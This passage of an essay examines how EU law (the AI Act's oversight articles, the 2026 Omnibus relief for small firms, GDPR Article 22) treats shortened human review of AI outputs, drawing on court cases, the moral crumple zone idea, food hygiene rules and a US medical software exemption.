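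An actualist would object if the rule then reverted to a full procedure that everybody ignores, since patients would be worse off than under the short check. The operator should instead have to stop using the AI system for that task. If the clinic can't justify the two-minute check when its year is up, and its doctors still won't do the eight-minute one, they should go back to writing the letters themselves.

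## How far does the law allow reduced oversight?

A clinic with good moral reasons for a two-minute check could still break the law by adopting it. Under the European Union's AI Act, smaller companies can do less paperwork, but no one may run a high-risk system with ineffective oversight. The Act doesn't specify how many steps oversight must involve or how long it must take, so a short procedure can be lawful if it is effective.

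The Act's oversight duties cover only high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, software that assesses whether people can repay a loan, and AI safety components in many medical devices. Coding agents and tools that draft letters to patients are probably not high-risk in most cases. Their users can then shorten a check without breaching the oversight articles, although a doctor who sends a harmful letter may still be negligent.

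### What Article 14 requires

Article 14 mainly binds the provider, the company that develops the system or sells it under its own name. The current text (European Commission, *Article 14*) requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can effectively oversee them during use. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret and overrule its output, and stop the system. The oversight measures must match the system's risks, autonomy and context of use, so a tool that suggests whom to interview first can probably have a lighter check than one that rejects applicants by itself.

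A company could argue that a short check is lawful because it catches more errors in practice than a long one that people skip. Article 14 partly supports this argument because oversight must be effective and address "reasonably foreseeable misuse", and a company can easily foresee that reviewers will start skimming after months of correct suggestions. But oversight must also aim to prevent or minimise risk. If staff would catch 90% of errors with the full procedure under supervision and 50% with the short one, a regulator could reply that the company should hire more reviewers. The duties do not apply yet, so the courts have not chosen between these readings.

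The article also requires providers to enable overseers to "remain aware" of automation bias. Awareness is a weak safeguard by itself, because a radiologist can know about the bias and still follow a wrong suggestion. A provider that relied on an on-screen warning would still have to show that the oversight was effective.

Article 14 requires a specific extra check for only one kind of system, remote biometric identification, such as cameras that match faces in a crowd to a list. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it. The Act's preamble, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, allows one of them to be the person using the system and suggests that an automatic log of the two verifications could be sufficient. But a log of two people's clicks can't show that they checked independently, which the nurses in the study of double-checking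 rarely did.

EU or national legislators can waive the second person's check for policing, migration, border control and asylum if they consider it disproportionate. This reduces oversight for some of the most likely users of such systems. But only legislators can waive the check, so a police force can't drop it on its own, even if its officers find it tedious.

### What an operator may change

Under the European Commission's *Article 26*, the organisation that uses the system, which the Act calls the deployer, must follow the provider's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It can decide how to organise its own staff and resources to carry out the measures the provider has specified.

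Suppose a hiring tool's instructions require recruiters to read the full application of everyone the software rejects. An employer can choose who reads them and when, but it can't decide to have only one in ten read. If it thinks a sample would be enough, it should ask the provider to test that and change the instructions. The provider is usually better placed to run the test because it can recruit reviewers from many customers.

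An employer that discovers its recruiters skip the reading has learned that it isn't following the instructions, which Article 26 requires it to do. If the recruiters do follow them and still miss serious errors, the employer may have reason to think the system presents a risk. It would then have to inform the provider and the authorities and suspend the system. These duties are sensible, but they give a nervous employer a reason not to test its recruiters by planting errors and counting how many they miss. A regulator could reduce this problem by treating operators that test themselves and act on the results more leniently than those that never test.

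Many operators currently have much weaker evidence of oversight than a test. *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, from the privacy professionals' association IAPP, describes teams that point to an organisational chart as proof of human oversight. A chart may show who has authority, but it does not show what training they have, how much time they have or which errors they catch.

### Less paperwork for smaller companies

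The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (European Parliament and Council of the European Union, 2026) amended the Act to make compliance easier. It entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to CADE's *AI Omnibus enters into force across the European Union* (2026). Several of its changes help small and medium-sized enterprises (SMEs), which have fewer than 250 staff, or small mid-caps, which are too large to count as SMEs but have fewer than 750 staff. Both definitions also include financial limits.

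| Relief | Who could use it before | Who can use it now |
|---|---|---|
| Simplified technical documentation | SMEs | SMEs and small mid-caps |
| Simplified parts of the quality management system | Microenterprises (fewer than ten staff) | SMEs |
| Maximum fine set at the lower of two limits | SMEs | SMEs and small mid-caps |
| Exemption from effective human oversight | Nobody | Nobody |

A quality management system is the provider's set of written policies and procedures for designing, testing and monitoring its product. Only SMEs without partner or linked companies can use the simplified version, so a large group can't qualify by setting up a small subsidiary. The European Commission's *Article 63* still requires these companies to meet every other requirement, explicitly including Article 14.

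Companies that breach the main duties for high-risk AI systems can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Poor oversight is still unlawful for small mid-caps, but they now face the lower of the two limits, so the maximum fine for one with a turnover of €100 million is €3 million.

Most of the paperwork relief goes to small companies that develop high-risk systems. A small rural hospital that buys such a system has no lighter duty to oversee it, even if nobody there can evaluate it. The European Commission has drafted a questionnaire to help some operators assess how a system affects people's rights (*Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment*). The questionnaire may save the hospital some hours of writing, but someone still has to do the checks.

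Paperwork and protection are not always easy to separate. A radiologist's log of corrections, for example, can reveal that the software misses one kind of bleed. The Act keeps the duty to store automatic logs for at least six months, with no exemption for small companies.

Providers and operators previously had to ensure, as far as they could, that their staff knew enough about AI. They now have to take measures to support that knowledge, but do not have to guarantee any particular level. People who oversee high-risk systems must still be competent and trained, so the weaker duty mainly affects other systems.

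The European Parliament and the Council also allowed the Commission to limit some requirements, including Article 14, for regulated products such as medical devices. The Commission may do so only if other EU product law protects people at least as well and the overall level of protection doesn't fall. It has until 2 August 2027 to specify the cases. This removes duplicate rules but doesn't excuse an operator whose staff neglect a check.

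### When the duties begin

The high-risk duties, including those on oversight, will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in the Act's list of sensitive uses, such as hiring and credit. For AI in regulated products, they will apply from 2 August 2028. The original dates were 2 August 2026 and 2 August 2027.

Systems already on the market before these dates are exempt from the duties until their design changes significantly. A hiring tool first sold in November 2027 could therefore stay exempt for years, and its provider would have a reason to avoid significant design changes. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design does not change.

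Organisations could use the delay to measure what their reviewers catch, but they have little official guidance on doing so. The Commission planned to publish guidelines in 2026 on the high-risk requirements and on the duties of providers and operators, according to the European Office of Cyprus' *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines*. That May it released three sets of draft guidelines, which explain which systems count as high-risk, according to Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high risk AI system* (2026). The Omnibus requires guidelines on Articles 14 and 26 but sets no deadline for them. Technical standards are also late, which is one reason the EU postponed the duties. Spain's AI agency, AESIA, has its own *Human oversight guideline*, which goes through Article 14 paragraph by paragraph.

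The missing guidance matters because the choice of test could decide whether a simplified procedure is lawful. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes a range from simple checklists to expensive experiments that measure how well oversight works. With a checklist, an employer passes if it has named a reviewer and installed a stop button, even if the reviewer catches no errors. An experiment with planted errors would reveal that failure, and could also show that another employer's shortened check works.

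### When a person's approval does not count

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already applies, including to systems outside the high-risk category. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them, such as the refusal of a loan. The right does not apply to decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or made with the person's explicit consent.

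Under guidelines that European data protection authorities revised in 2018, a company cannot avoid the rule by having an employee routinely approve the machine's results without any real influence on them. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and must consider all the relevant data.

The Amsterdam Court of Appeal applied this idea in April 2023 to drivers whose accounts Uber had deactivated over suspected fraud. Uber said its staff had reviewed the cases. The court found that their involvement was little more than symbolic, partly because Uber had not explained what qualifications and knowledge they had.

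Later that year, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice went further and held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on the score when deciding whether to grant a loan. Article 22 can still apply to the score even if a bank employee is involved at the end of the process.

Testing reviewers with planted errors would give better evidence of whether they influence the outcome than counting how often they overrule the system. If they catch most of the wrongly refused loans in a test, their employer has that evidence. A short check could pass a test that a long procedure existing only on paper would fail.

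Where Article 22's contract or consent exception applies, a company can also let the system decide, provided that people can ask for a human to intervene and can contest the result. This is more honest than nominal review, and reviewers then spend their time on disputed cases. It works badly for people who don't realise the decision was wrong. A high-risk system would also still need effective oversight under the AI Act.

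### Who answers for an impossible check?

Suppose an employer gives one recruiter 400 rejected applications to review in an eight-hour day. If she takes no breaks, she has 72 seconds for each. She misses a qualified applicant whom the software rejected over an employment gap, and her name is on the approval of that rejection.

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish called this position a moral crumple zone in a 2019 article. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argued that the nearest human in an automated system can absorb the blame and protect the technology and the company behind it, even though that person had little control over what happened.

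After the crash in Tempe, for example, prosecutors decided in 2019 that they had no basis for charging Uber with a crime, but they later charged the operator with negligent homicide. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years of supervised probation. Federal investigators had blamed the company as well as the operator.

One reply is that some people in this position deserve a share of the blame. The operator in Tempe could have watched the road instead of a television show, and an operator who knows she will never be held responsible for missing a hazard has less reason to watch for one. Another is that the law often makes the organisation pay. Employers are generally liable for harm their employees negligently cause at work, and Uber settled with the dead woman's family within two weeks. On this view, the crumple zone is a bigger problem for criminal law and careers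 than for compensation.

Both replies have some merit, but neither justifies blaming the recruiter. It is fair to judge her by what a competent person would have caught in the same time with the same information. If careful recruiters catch 90% of planted errors at 72 seconds each and she catches almost none, she has probably neglected her job. If they catch only 10%, the employer has assigned a check that people can't perform. Article 26 requires the organisation to provide competent and properly supported overseers, so the recruiter's signature shouldn't protect it.

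New EU product liability rules could also make it harder for manufacturers to avoid liability by blaming a human reviewer. The rules cover software placed on the market after 9 December 2026. If defective software and a nurse's mistake in overseeing it together injure a patient, the patient can claim full compensation from the manufacturer, which may then try to recover a share from the hospital. But the rules mainly cover physical and psychological injury, property damage and lost data, so a rejected job applicant would have to rely on other laws, such as those against discrimination.

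In a 2022 article, the public policy researcher Ben Green examined 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms and argued that people are largely unable to do what such policies expect. He proposed that, before deploying an algorithm, agencies should have to justify using it at all and show evidence that the planned oversight works. This requirement would have stopped the employer before it assigned anyone 400 applications a day.

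### What small food businesses may simplify

EU food hygiene law has let small businesses use simpler safety procedures for two decades. Regulation 852/2004 requires food businesses other than farms to follow a method called hazard analysis and critical control points. The business identifies hazards, finds the steps where it can control them, sets limits for those steps, monitors them, corrects failures, checks that the system works and keeps records. A factory may need a team of specialists to do this, and a sandwich shop can't afford such a team.

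The regulation requires records that suit the nature and size of the business. Under its preamble, good hygiene practices can sometimes replace the monitoring of specific control points, and a limit need not always be a number. For example, a cook may be able to check that a stew is boiling instead of recording its temperature. In 2017, the European Food Safety Authority proposed a simplified approach for five kinds of small shop, including butchers and bakers. Under this approach, shopkeepers need to know the general types of hazard and how to control them, but not the details of each bacterium.

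This goes further than the AI Act's simplified forms, because it changes what people do as well as what they write down. But the food must still be safe, the business must be able to show the authorities that it complies, and inspectors can visit. Trade bodies can write guides to good practice, which national authorities assess, so that bakers don't each have to invent a procedure. The law adjusts the method to the business's size and the nature of its work, so a large factory can't qualify by neglecting its records.

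Regulators could treat AI oversight similarly. A trade body could develop a short check for a common hiring tool, test it with planted errors and submit the results to the authority. Small employers could then use the check without running their own trials.

The comparison has an important limit. Heating chicken to 70°C for two minutes kills the usual dangerous bacteria in any kitchen, so a cook can rely on a laboratory's result. But the share of errors someone catches in a two-minute check depends on the reviewer and the AI system, and could change with the next software update. A guide to AI oversight would therefore need to be retested regularly and have an expiry date.

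### An American exemption based on review

In 2016, the US Congress amended the law to exempt from medical device regulation certain software that gives recommendations to health professionals. One condition is that professionals can independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that they don't rely primarily on the software. The exemption excludes software that analyses medical images, so a tool that sorts mammograms remains a regulated device.

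Under the Commission's draft guidelines, an AI system can be high-risk even when a person is involved, according to Arthur Cox's *EU AI Act Commission Draft Guidelines High Risk AI Systems*. Human oversight is one of the requirements a high-risk system has to meet.

The American rule exempts many simple tools from a costly approval process, and doctors may benefit from getting them sooner. To qualify, the software must be designed to let a doctor check its reasoning, but the rule requires no evidence that doctors do so. In 2022 guidance that it has since revised, the US Food and Drug Administration warned that people are more prone to automation bias when they have little time to decide. A doctor who accepts a wrong recommendation in a hurry may face a malpractice claim, even though nobody had to test whether doctors could catch the error.

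Utah's prescription pilot requires more evidence than this exemption does, because it starts with full review.
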